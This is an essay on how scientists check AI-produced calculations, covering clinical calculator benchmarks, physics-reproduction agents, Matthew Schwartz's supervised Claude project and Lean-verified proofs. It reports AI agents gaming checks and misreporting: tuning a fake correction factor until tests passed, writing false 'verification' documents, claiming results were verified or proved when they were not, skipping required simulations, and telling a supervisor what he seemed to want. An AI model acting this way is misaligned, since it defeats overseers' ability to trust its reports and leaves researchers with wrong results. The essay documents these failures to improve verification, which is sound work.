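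Other errors came from the way Khandekar and colleagues built the answer key. GPT-4 had extracted many of the inputs, and mistakes remained even after medical professionals reviewed them. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate the answers with search and Python, and kept a new answer only when most of five runs agreed. They estimate that at least 27% of the original answers were wrong or impossible to compute. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases themselves, and agreed with the new answer in 37 and with the original in 10. Leading models scored 16 to 23 percentage points lower against the original key than against the corrected one, so low scores from the early years of the benchmark partly reflect errors in the key.

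Automation can produce calculators faster than experts can check them. *AgentMD* describes a system that wrote more than 2,000 risk calculators from the abstracts of medical papers. In a sample of 100, the programs passed 91.6% of their tests. A user can't tell from a calculator's output whether it is faulty.

Testing a program on a few solved cases catches many mistakes, but not those in branches that the cases never reach. Zhong and colleagues' calculator for steroid doses had gone through this kind of testing. It searched a drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains the shorter word, so it treated every hydrocortisone dose as cortisone. When asked to convert 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone to dexamethasone, it returned 4.89 mg. The usual equivalence of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone gives 6.11 mg. The benchmark's answer is 6.029 mg, the result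 of rounding the conversion factor from 0.0375 to 0.037.

### Programs that run but compute the wrong model

Most medical calculators fit on a few lines, but a physics simulation can involve hundreds of decisions about equations, starting values and numerical methods, and the program can still run when one of them is wrong. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the full text of 30 published physics papers and asked them to write the code from scratch and reproduce the numerical results. Because the agents had the papers, they did not need to remember the methods.

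One task concerned the structure of atomic nuclei. In the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method, each proton and neutron moves in a field that all of them produce together. The program starts with a guessed distribution of the particles, computes the field, solves for each particle's state in it, and gets a new distribution. It repeats this until the distribution and the field agree. The paper's version also includes the interaction between a particle's spin and its orbit, and an effective mass that varies with the particle's state.

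The agent wrote a program that solved a simplified Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, for one particle at a time in a fixed field. This left out the cycle, and so ignored how the field depends on the particles. The program calculated the total binding energies and sizes of the nuclei reasonably well, but its energies for individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, when the task allowed an error of 0.5 million. A user who checked only the size and total energy of a nucleus would have accepted the program.

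Qiu and colleagues found that no agent fully reproduced a single paper. The best agent, which used GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the papers' methods but 21% for the accuracy of its data. In one task, an agent wrote much of the required simulation but then drew the figures from decay curves with constants typed in by hand. Agents rarely tested their routines on simple cases with known answers, which is how a physicist would usually catch mistakes.

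Wrong programs often give no warning. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) illustrates this with the time step in a simulation of moving atoms. Suppose a user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds. A step of 1 femtosecond wastes computing time but gives valid results, and a step of 10 crashes the program at once. A step of 3 runs to the end but corrupts the results, and the only way to find the mistake is to read the script. Rerunning the program doesn't reveal the mistake either. *ScienceIDE* (2026) describes a failed and a successful repair to the same scientific code, and both versions passed when each was compared with repeated runs of itself.

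Supplying reference material still helps with harder problems. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) found that an astrophysics agent scored close to zero on a set of tasks without background material and 0.85 out of 1 with it. The agent failed mainly by writing valid code that produced plausible but inaccurate results.

An agent that uses established software does not have to write a solver, but it must still choose the settings. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) tested recent agents on scientific programs and found 20 failed runs in which a setting contradicted the problem. In one kind of failure, the setting fixed the pressure gradient at zero, even though that gradient was supposed to drive the flow. The agent's written answer usually described the physics correctly even though the settings did not match it. In four other runs, the agent skipped the simulation and submitted a formula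 or its own calculation instead. Agents often checked that the output file had the right number of rows, but this does not verify the values in them.

Code can also pass its tests because it was fitted to the expected results. *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026) describes how a physicist supervised Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for 12 working days as it built software to predict how galaxies cluster. The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting coefficients in a design that could not represent the physics. It also added a correction factor and tuned it until the results matched those of an established program, and the software then passed every test. The factor corresponded to nothing in the theory, and the predictions would have been wrong for a universe with any other parameters.

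## The case for an expert following every step

Tests did not expose the false correction factor in the galaxy software, but a physicist who knew the theory could spot it. Some scientists conclude that a derived result can be trusted only if someone competent has followed the derivation. In their view, a plausible number, a smooth curve or a passed test cannot replace following each step.

Matthew Schwartz's *Vibe physics* (2026), a guest post on Anthropic's website, describes what following every step involved in one project. Schwartz is a Harvard physics professor who wrote a textbook on quantum field theory. In the last two weeks of December 2025, he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force. He deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

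### The physics problem

When an electron collides with its antiparticle, a positron, the two can annihilate into a quark and an antiquark, which may radiate gluons, the particles that carry the strong force. Physicists call all of these partons. Each energetic parton produces a narrow spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter describes the shape of the debris in one number. Physicists find three perpendicular axes and work out the share of the momentum along each: λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃. The shares add up to 1, and

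C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

Two jets that fly apart back to back have shares of 1, 0 and 0, so C = 0. Debris that spreads evenly in all directions has three shares of 1/3, so C = 1. The momenta of three partons must add up to zero, so the partons lie in a plane and one share is 0. In their most even arrangement, three equal partons fly off at 120° to each other, which gives shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and C = 3/4. Any higher value requires a fourth parton outside the plane.

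Each extra parton multiplies an event's probability by roughly α_s, the strength of the strong force, which is about 0.12 at a typical collider energy. The simplest calculation includes only three partons, so its prediction drops abruptly to zero at C = 3/4, a feature physicists call the Sudakov shoulder. Better calculations add corrections in powers of α_s, but near the shoulder these corrections contain logarithms of the distance from it. At C = 0.751, for example, the logarithm is ln 0.001 = −6.9, and its square times α_s is 5.7, ignoring constant factors. Each correction can therefore be larger than the last, and the usual approximation fails.

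Resummation adds up the largest logarithmic terms from every order of perturbation theory at once. It relies on a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that physicists can calculate separately. In this case, the parts are a hard function for the creation of the three energetic partons, jet functions for the sprays of particles around them, and a soft function for low-energy radiation. An error in the formula makes every later result wrong.

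### 102 tasks and 110 drafts

Schwartz allowed himself only text prompts. He could not edit files or paste in his own calculations, but he could paste in work that GPT and Gemini had produced from text prompts. A single prompt for the whole paper had failed with every leading model, so he asked Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 for plans and had them merge the best ideas. Claude then divided the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages.

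Claude kept a file for each task and a summary for each stage so it could look up earlier results. The first file, Anthropic's *Task 1.1*, reviews a 2022 paper in which Schwartz and two colleagues resummed the shoulders of two other measures of an event's shape. Claude needed watching even at this stage. It said it was ready for the second stage after doing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first.

By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. The finished paper appeared on 5 January 2026, after more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates the project would have taken one to two years with a second-year graduate student, or three to five months working alone. He says Claude made his research ten times faster, which fits his estimate for working alone better than his estimate for working with a student.

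### The errors and how he found them

The first draft looked professional, but a term containing ln 3 seemed off to Schwartz. When he questioned it, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". Claude had adjusted parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for why they didn't.

After a few more days of corrections, Schwartz asked Claude to look for further errors, and it could find none. He then had it draw an uncertainty band. Physicists estimate the effect of missing corrections by varying the energy scales in the hard, jet and soft parts of the calculation and seeing how far the curve moves. Claude dropped the hard variations because they were too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The plot looked just as Schwartz had hoped, but he came to see it as "too good" and decided he would have to check every step himself.

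One of the checks was false. When expanded in powers of α_s, a correct resummed formula must reproduce the ordinary calculation in its first terms. Schwartz asked Claude to confirm this, and it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that were not in the paper. It justified them with a "standard" consistency condition that it had not worked through. When he challenged it, Claude conceded that the document was "not a verification".

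The draft also stated, without a derivation, that a soft gluon raises C in proportion to its energy. Schwartz thought the setup looked wrong and told Claude to start from scratch. Claude then found that the increase depends on the square of the gluon's momentum out of the plane of the jets. A reader could have caught the original error from the definition of C. If the gluon stays in the plane, λ₃ is still 0, so C cannot rise above 3/4 whatever the gluon's energy.

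The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. He then told Claude that its treatment of the jets was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude did so and corrected the results that depended on it.

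So Claude could derive the right formula, but it had used a familiar one instead. According to the finished paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder* (2026), the problem needs new jet and soft functions specific to the C-parameter, which Claude could not have recalled. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern in early attempts to reproduce research, where models carry out the standard procedures correctly but fail at the key nonstandard step.

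### Standard checks and second opinions

Claude did not know which checks to run, so Schwartz took it through the usual ones in his field, and each exposed bugs in the equations or the code. One was a comparison with known limits. Another was renormalization group invariance. The hard, jet and soft parts each depend on an arbitrary energy scale μ, but the physical prediction cannot. In a simplified case where the prediction is the product H·J·S, the three dependences must cancel:

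d ln H/d ln μ + d ln J/d ln μ + d ln S/d ln μ = 0

A mistake in how one part depends on μ breaks the cancellation. Claude did each check in about five minutes once Schwartz had named it, whereas a student who did not know the check might need two weeks.

Schwartz also had Claude write out every calculation in full and asked GPT and Gemini to check them. The models caught some of each other's errors, and GPT solved an integral for the soft function, which Claude then used. Schwartz took agreement among all three as a good sign, but he still found a few places where they had all missed the same terms.

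One of these involved a leftover ln(4π). Calculations of this kind produce infinite terms, which come with constants that include ln(4π). The usual convention, MS-bar, subtracts both together. None of the three models applied this convention correctly, so a vote among them would not have revealed the mistake.

Schwartz tried several kinds of instruction, with mixed results:

| Instruction | How far it helped |
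|---|---|
| Do one task at a time and write a summary before going on | It kept a long project in order, but he still had to watch for skipped and merged tasks |
| Compare the draft with the task files one by one | It often turned up formulas that did not match Claude's own notes |
| Never use "this becomes" or "for consistency" to skip a step; show the calculation or say "I don't know" | It helped a little, but Claude still wrote "verified" without checking |
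| Check again, until nothing new turns up | It found errors that a single request missed, but not the wrong factorization formula |
| Write down the conventions and keep to them | Claude kept going back to textbook conventions |
| Derive the jet function from first principles | It fixed the central formula, once Schwartz had found the error |

Pushing Claude to think hard about a point could also backfire, because it would eventually give Schwartz the answer he seemed to want, even if it had no justification for it.

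### Do newer models still need this?

Opus 4.5 is now an old model, and Schwartz's account, which Anthropic published, covers only one project, but other first-hand accounts describe similar problems. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific teams that include AI agents, discusses an expert who used GPT-5 in 2025 to model how thermonuclear burning spreads. The model's output was prematurely confident and smoothed over difficulties, which the expert had to correct.

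Accounts from the second half of 2026 are more varied. The physicists Giorgio Parisi and Francesco Zamponi had been stuck on a problem about jamming, in which a disordered system suddenly becomes rigid. Lee (2026) reports in *Claude's Solution to Decades-Long Math Mystery Is 'Essentially Correct,' Physicists Say* that Claude's first proof contained many errors but took a promising approach, which the two physicists developed into a simple solution. A user who checked only whether the proof was correct would have discarded that approach.

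*A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work* (Tangermann, 2026) reported in August that the science communicator Paul Sutter had presented AI-made results to colleagues, one of whom pointed out that they were wrong. In September, John Sous, a physicist at Yale, wrote in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that leading models still drift during research projects, make inconsistent choices and forget earlier work. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a November test of agents on whole research projects, describes agents that listed sources of error in an experiment but left out one that an atomic physicist would naturally consider, Rydberg decay (the loss of atoms from a highly excited state).

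Other accounts suggest that close supervision is no longer always necessary. *It Got to My Field* (2026), a post on the blog 4gravitons by a former researcher in particle theory, describes a problem that Anthropic staff solved with Claude for about $1,000. The method was difficult, but several papers had already explained it, and Claude needed little guidance, though the blogger had not seen the logs. Another group got most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI, which gives the result some independent support.

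Schwartz himself has changed his method. His *BootLoops* (2026) describes a collection of programs that Claude runs and extends, while a person sets the targets and standards. The programs compute every number and symbol, so that "no result rests on the model's judgment". For example, users can check a formula for an integral to hundreds of digits against a separate numerical calculation. This leaves the expert with much less to check, but someone must still choose the right integral.

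Schwartz's *Claude-shaped science* (2026) describes using these tools in other sciences, where the results were often correct but unremarkable until specialists suggested better questions. According to the Chinese outlet DeepTech (2026), Claude often falsely claimed breakthroughs in physics, and Schwartz could tell immediately. In unfamiliar fields he could not dispute such claims himself, so he asked specialists to judge them. An expert in one field cannot competently follow derivations in every other field.

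### The cost in expert time

The obvious objection to having an expert follow every step is that it takes a lot of time, and models are now often right. Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist, and his colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them after one prompt each, at an average cost of less than $3 per correct answer. If an expert needed half a day to follow each solution, checking all 50 would take 25 working days to find one wrong answer.

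These figures apply to self-contained problems with definite answers. A research project links many steps, so small error rates compound, as they do with the inputs to a medical calculator. If errors were independent and nobody corrected them, a model that got each task right 98% of the time would get all 102 tasks right in 13% of projects. *TheoPhysEval* (2026), the paper on Raju's test, notes that researchers normally examine an agent's output and ask for refinements, and that agents cannot yet take on a major physics problem alone.

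An expert may be able to save time by concentrating on the physics, but has to know which steps are safe to skip. *Physics Is All You Need?* counts 15 occasions in the galaxy project that called for supervision. The agent resolved ten by itself, including errors of convention and mistakes in copying an algorithm. In Schwartz's project, however, the worst error was in a formula that looked routine.

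Delegating the reading to another model is cheaper but introduces its own errors. In *FrontierPhysics*, a reviewing agent sometimes marked correct work as wrong because it had not followed the marking instructions. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, describes a similar problem on a larger scale in a recent attempt to audit the astrophysics literature. He examines a claim that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published papers, based on detailed checks of 659 of them. His colleague Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of the reported errors. The first on the list concerned a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the wording was perhaps generous, but it was supported by evidence and was not an error. Durrett concludes that people were spending their time correcting the AI's mistakes.

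### Experts who are wrong

Schwartz at first missed the wrong factorization formula, which shows that expert reading does not guarantee that errors are caught. Raju's test is further evidence. GPT-6 Astra initially seemed to have solved nearly 90% of the problems. When Raju and his colleagues showed it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in the human answers instead. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, had written one of those answers. He told Kagan-Kans that he now runs one of his old papers through Astra every day and that it returns comments on nearly all of them.

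Answer keys for other physics tests have the same weakness. Sous and his colleagues had physicists re-examine 250 answers that the original graders had marked wrong. The model had made physics errors in only 12 of them, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).

Defenders of expert supervision can accept all this. Raju's team could find the mistakes in its answer key because it had written solutions to compare with the model's. Two conflicting numbers alone would not have shown which was right. An expert and a model can also catch different errors when they check each other's steps. But in Schwartz's project, this worked only because he kept looking for errors after the models had agreed.

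### Work that nobody can read

Some results are too long for any expert to follow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The proof had 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

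In a case like this, a program follows the derivation more strictly than a person could. A human reader confirms that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. Physicists have long worked in a similar way with programs that reduce millions of integrals to a few. They understand the method and test the program, but do not read every line of output.

Most scientific calculations have no such formal proof, and many depend on choices that a proof checker cannot make. Lean could confirm that a resummed distribution follows from a factorization formula, but not that the formula describes the right physical system, unless someone had also formalised that part of the physics. For now, an expert usually has to make this judgement. The expert can at least ask for the derivation in pieces short enough to read, as Schwartz did with his task files.

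Supervision also requires people who can do it. Schwartz was glad to hand over routine calculations, but he acknowledges that graduate students learn largely by doing them. A student who never does such a calculation may not recognise a stray ln 3 in someone else's. Douglas Natelson, a physicist who responded to the project in *AI and the practice of theoretical physics* (2026), doubts that universities can stop worrying about training experts.

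## The case for testing the result and ignoring the route

Anyone who doubts that 8,051 = 83 × 97 can check by multiplying. It makes no difference whether the person who found the factors used a clever method or guessed. Some people would treat a model's calculations the same way, letting the model recall a formula, derive it or fit it to examples as long as an independent test confirms the result. In *We have proof automation now*, the programmer Adam Langley (2026) applies this view to computer-checked proofs: "Once the statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant". He adds that this is true only in theory, because people also have to maintain proofs, and very complicated ones can exhaust a computer's memory.

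Suppose a model interpolates between examples and answers 25 minutes to the cooling problem. By Newton's law of cooling, the object would be at 20 + 60 × 2^(−2.5) = 30.6 °C after 25 minutes, not 30 °C, so the user can tell that the answer is wrong without seeing the working. But the user first had to find the hidden parameters, which was most of the original problem. Checking the factors of 8,051 by multiplying 83 by 97 is much easier than finding them, but not every scientific question has such an easy check.

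### Testing a formula for a two-step reaction

Some tests of a finished formula are much stronger than others, as a simple chemical example shows. Substance A turns into B, and B turns into C. Yablonsky, Constales and Marin (2010), in *Coincidences in chemical kinetics*, give the equations for the three amounts:

dA/dt = −k₁A

dB/dt = k₁A − k₂B

dC/dt = k₂B

The rate constants k₁ and k₂ set how fast A and B disappear. If the reaction starts with an amount A₀ of A and nothing else, B rises to a peak and then falls. The peak comes at time ln(k₁/k₂)/(k₁ − k₂), and its height is

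B_max = A₀·(k₁/k₂)^(k₂/(k₂ − k₁))

With k₁ = 0.2 and k₂ = 0.1 per minute and A₀ = 1, the exponent is 0.1/(−0.1) = −1, so the peak is 2⁻¹ = 0.5 and occurs after 6.93 minutes.

Suppose a model writes k₁ instead of k₂ in the numerator of the exponent. The exponent becomes −2 and the answer becomes 0.25. The table compares this mistake with another plausible one, a reversed sign in the exponent.

| Test | Right formula | k₁ on top of the exponent | Sign of the exponent reversed |
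|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Same as A₀ | Same as A₀ | Same as A₀ |
| Limit k₁ = k₂ | A₀/e | A₀/e | A₀·e |
| Limit k₂ → 0 | A₀ | 0 | A₀ |
| Value for k₁ = 0.2, k₂ = 0.1, A₀ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |

Checking units is the weakest test. The ratio k₁/k₂ and the exponent have no units, so all three formulas pass. A units check would catch a missing A₀ but not a wrong pure number.

Schwartz's comparison with known limits tested limiting cases, which are special cases whose answers are easier to find. Here the exponent divides by zero when k₁ = k₂, but we can find the limit by making k₁ slightly larger, say k₂(1 + ε). The right formula then becomes A₀·(1 + ε)^(−1/ε), which approaches A₀/e as ε shrinks. The wrong exponent only multiplies this by 1/(1 + ε), which approaches 1, so the wrong formula has the same limit and passes the test.

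The limit k₂ → 0 does expose the mistake. If B never decays, all of A ends up as B, so B's peak must approach A₀, but the wrong formula approaches zero.

The wrong formula is the right one with k₁ and k₂ swapped, so no test that sets the two equal can detect the error. The formula with the reversed sign does the opposite, passing the test with k₂ → 0 and failing the one with k₁ = k₂, where it gives 2.7 times as much B as there was A to begin with. Experts make this kind of mistake too. The preprint by Yablonsky and colleagues gives a formula for the amount of A left at the peak with the sign of the exponent reversed, so for k₂ = k₁/2 the result is four times the starting amount instead of a quarter of it.

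The user can check a result by substituting it into the original equations. At the peak, B is neither rising nor falling, so it must form as fast as it decays, which means k₁A = k₂B. After 6.93 minutes A is 0.25, so B forms at 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 per minute. A value of 0.5 for B balances this, since it decays at 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 per minute, whereas at 0.25 B would decay at only 0.025 and still be rising. The user must also check the starting amounts, because doubling A, B and C throughout still satisfies all three equations.

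A computer algebra program, which manipulates symbols by fixed rules, can solve the equations and divide the model's formula by the result. For the wrong exponent, the ratio simplifies to k₂/k₁, which equals 1 only when the two constants are equal. This tests the formula for every pair of constants at once, whereas substituting numbers tests only one pair.

A numerical solution follows the reaction in small steps without using a formula for the peak, so a mistake in the algebra can't affect it. In each one-minute step, a fifth of A turns into B and a tenth of the existing B turns into C. After two steps B is 0.34, already above the supposed maximum of 0.25, and it later peaks at 0.539. Steps of 0.1 minutes give a peak of 0.504, and steps of 0.01 minutes give 0.500. The choice of constants still matters. With k₁ = 0.11 and k₂ = 0.10, the right peak is 0.386 and the wrong formula gives 0.350,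 a 9% difference that a generous tolerance would accept.

In a formal proof, a computer checks every logical step from the equations to the formula, for all permitted values of the constants. This is the strongest test of the mathematics, but like all the tests above, it assumes the three equations are correct.

Only measurement can test whether the equations describe the real reaction. If A turned into B and C in parallel, B would never peak. Yablonsky and colleagues also show that the curves for A and B can cross at most once in a two-step reaction, so a second crossing in the data would rule out the two-step mechanism.

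The order of strength is approximate. Checking the limit k₂ → 0 takes a few seconds and exposes a mistake that a numerical solution with nearly equal constants could miss. A check is informative if a wrong answer would probably fail it. Suppose 80% of a model's formulas are right. If 90% of its wrong formulas would pass a check, then passing raises the probability that a formula is right from 80% to only 82%. If 5% of them would pass, it raises the probability to 99%. One way to test a check is to put a deliberate mistake into the formula, such as swapping two constants, and see whether the formula fails the check.

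### A formula for gluons

*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, published by Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues in February 2026, presents a formula that an OpenAI model proposed, along with several tests of it. The paper studies scattering amplitudes, which give the probabilities of particle collisions. A gluon has positive or negative helicity, depending on whether it spins along its direction of motion or against it. Textbooks state that if exactly one gluon has negative helicity, the amplitude is zero at tree level, the simplest approximation.

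The textbook argument depends on a mathematical choice that becomes impossible when the momenta line up in a special way, the half-collinear regime. In *On theoretical physics, AI and human creativity*, Krys concludes that people almost certainly found this exception without AI. Krys, who wrote a PhD thesis on such amplitudes, also explains that the regime does not exist in ordinary spacetime and requires either complex momenta or a spacetime with two dimensions of time. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the amplitudes still vanish for generic momenta.

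Researchers calculated the amplitudes by hand for three to six gluons, and the expression for six had 32 terms. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro reduced these expressions to short products in a special region where one gluon decays into all the others, then proposed a formula for any number n of gluons. The formula multiplies n − 2 factors, each of which is half the sum of two signs, so each factor and the final result can only be −1, 0 or 1.

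At this point the model had produced the general formula by fitting a pattern to four cases. Such patterns can fail. If straight lines join every pair of points on a circle, the lines divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. For six points the maximum is 31, although doubling would give 32.

An internal version of GPT-5.2 then worked for about 12 hours, arrived at the same formula and proved it. According to Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics*, this was a new session, but its prompt included what the team had already learned, so its agreement with the earlier session is weak evidence for the formula. The proof is stronger evidence. It starts from a recursion, a rule that builds each amplitude from smaller ones. This is equivalent to the standard method of adding up all the Feynman diagrams. In the special region, all but one term of the recursion vanish, and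 the remaining term simplifies to the formula for every n.

The authors ran three kinds of check:

- They verified that the formula satisfies the recursion, which amounts to substituting it into the original equations. This covers every n, but only in the special region.
- They checked a limiting case, Weinberg's soft theorem. When one gluon's energy approaches zero, the amplitude must become the one for n − 1 gluons times half the sum of two signs. If the last gluon is the one that loses its energy, the formula's last factor is exactly this half-sum. A wrong formula with the same limit would also pass.
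- They checked identities that relate amplitudes with the gluons in different orders. These would expose many wrong formulas, but cannot single out the right one.

The physicists did examine the route, spending a week breaking down the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*. Two of the authors worked for OpenAI, so later work by others is useful confirmation. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (2026) reaches the four-gluon amplitude by a different calculation, in a curved spacetime. *Gluons and Knots* (2026) reinterprets the amplitudes in terms of knots and finds that many of the apparent jumps in the original long expression are not real features of the amplitude, so an expression that gives correct values can still be misleading about the physics.

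Checking can also take longer than the calculation. The team next asked ChatGPT to extend the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Latent Space reports that ChatGPT produced 110 pages in about a day and the physicists then spent three weeks verifying the results.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The proof by Alpöge and Claude is a purer case, because nobody could read its 17 million lines before accepting the result. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it on four grounds the day after the proof's release.

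| What the community checked | How | What this rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is right | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | A proof of some other claim under the same name |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | Missing or broken parts |
| The code proves that statement | Two tools compared the theorem with a separate file that held only the statement | Code that quietly changes what is to be proved |
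| The proof is valid | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, went through the export | Invalid steps, and bugs that affect only one checker |

The statement itself takes a few lines. The zeta function takes a complex number s and encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The theorem is that if the function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist can check this against a textbook in a minute, assuming Mathlib defines the zeta function correctly.

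*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also lists the axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. The theorem uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This check rules out the possibility that the result was simply added as an axiom. On the day of the release, one of the checkers went through the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds.

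People need much longer to work through the proof. With the help of three AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The 22 November draft was 265 pages long and still assumed thirteen hypotheses without proving them, though the Lean proof covers the whole argument. Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the theorem was true while they were still working out why. Three days later, Anthropic staff and Claude released a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements, and Rubinstein confirmed that it passes the same kinds of check.

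### What Lean guarantees

Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel can confirm every step, so a user has to trust the kernel but not the model that wrote the proof. In July 2026, a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture briefly passed the kernel's checks by exploiting a bug, as Paulson (2026) describes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number, and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error of this kind that the main kernel had missed.

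Lean's developers responded with more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean now comes with four besides its own kernel. One of them, con-leche, has a formal proof that it cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under close human supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so con-leche is not completely independent of that kernel. A bug in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause errors, so the developers produced a second version in another programming language.

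Breitner (2026), the designer of con-leche, regards deliberate cheating as a theoretical worry so far. He writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to.

None of these checkers can test whether the formal statement is the one people meant. For example, the wrong formula for the peak of B correctly gives the amount of A left at that moment. If a formal statement named A where the user meant B, Lean and every other checker would accept a proof that the value is 0.25.

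Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, shows a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this version, so the mistake would come to light. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is more dangerous. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw Lean code beside the paper could easily assume so.

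Models can make the same mistake when they report their own work. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) used language models to translate the proofs in statistics papers into Lean. A model working without the project's controls reported some results as proved when it had proved only a narrower statement than the paper's. One of the controls was to compare each formal statement with the paper before starting the proof.

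Reading the statement can also be a large job. An AI system has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups, the theorem's exceptional cases. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-written proofs as potentially malicious and recommends a strict comparison with a trusted statement, but the comparison works only if a person has read that statement.

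### When the check shares the mistake

A test can miss a mistake if the model that made the mistake also chooses or runs the test. Suppose a model misreads the reaction problem and takes 0.1 as the rate for A and 0.2 as the rate for B. If it then writes a numerical simulation from the same misreading, the formula and the simulation will both give the same wrong peak for B, 0.25. A user can avoid this by writing down the equations and constants before asking the model.

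The physicist Steve Hsu found that using several models is not always enough. He published a paper in *Physics Letters B* built around an idea from GPT-5, a test of whether certain changes to quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. The changes make the theory nonlinear, so the forces on a system depend on its own quantum state. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* describes his method, in which one model generates an idea and a second checks it. He used GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, then DeepSeek and Grok for the final rounds.

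In *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, Oppenheim (2025) shows that the test detects whether a theory is built from local pieces, in which each term refers to a single point in space, rather than whether it is nonlinear. Steven Weinberg's nonlinear theory passes the test, although two physicists had shown 35 years earlier that it conflicts with relativity. Hsu had recognised that the test was not sufficient, but Oppenheim argues that Hsu's proposed remedy did not address the problem. When Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review Hsu's paper, none of them found the error until he directed them to it.

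A test also loses its value if the model has access to the answers while it works, as Claude did with the galaxy software. Someone who wants to ignore the route therefore still needs to know whether the model had that access. A result that the user has withheld from the model is a much better test. Finding out whether a model fitted its answer to a known result takes other experiments, such as changing the numbers in the problem.

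### Questions with nothing to prove

Oppenheim suggests in *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025) that mathematicians took up AI before physicists partly because Lean can verify what it produces. Much of empirical science has nothing comparable. Lean could confirm that the Cockcroft–Gault equation gives 30.28 for the 51-year-old patient, but the equation was fitted to measurements on other patients and can't be proved from any law. A doctor who needs the patient's actual clearance can measure it by collecting his urine for a day.

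The models' conflicting estimates of how much of the iron–cobalt alloy had recrystallised all lie between 0 and 100%, and none breaks a physical law or fails a check of units. An engineer can settle the question only by heating a sample and examining its grains.

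## Do examples in the prompt help the model recall a formula or replace it?

Bare examples can make a model less likely to use the correct formula. Jang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 used the governing law less often with ten bare examples in the prompt, even though that law had generated all of them.

### Sixty tasks in five sciences

Jang and colleagues wrote 60 tasks based on textbook laws, twelve each in biology, chemistry, economics, geoscience and physics. In each task, the solver must infer between one and four hidden parameters before computing the answer. The tasks include the cooling problem and the peak of B in a two-step reaction.

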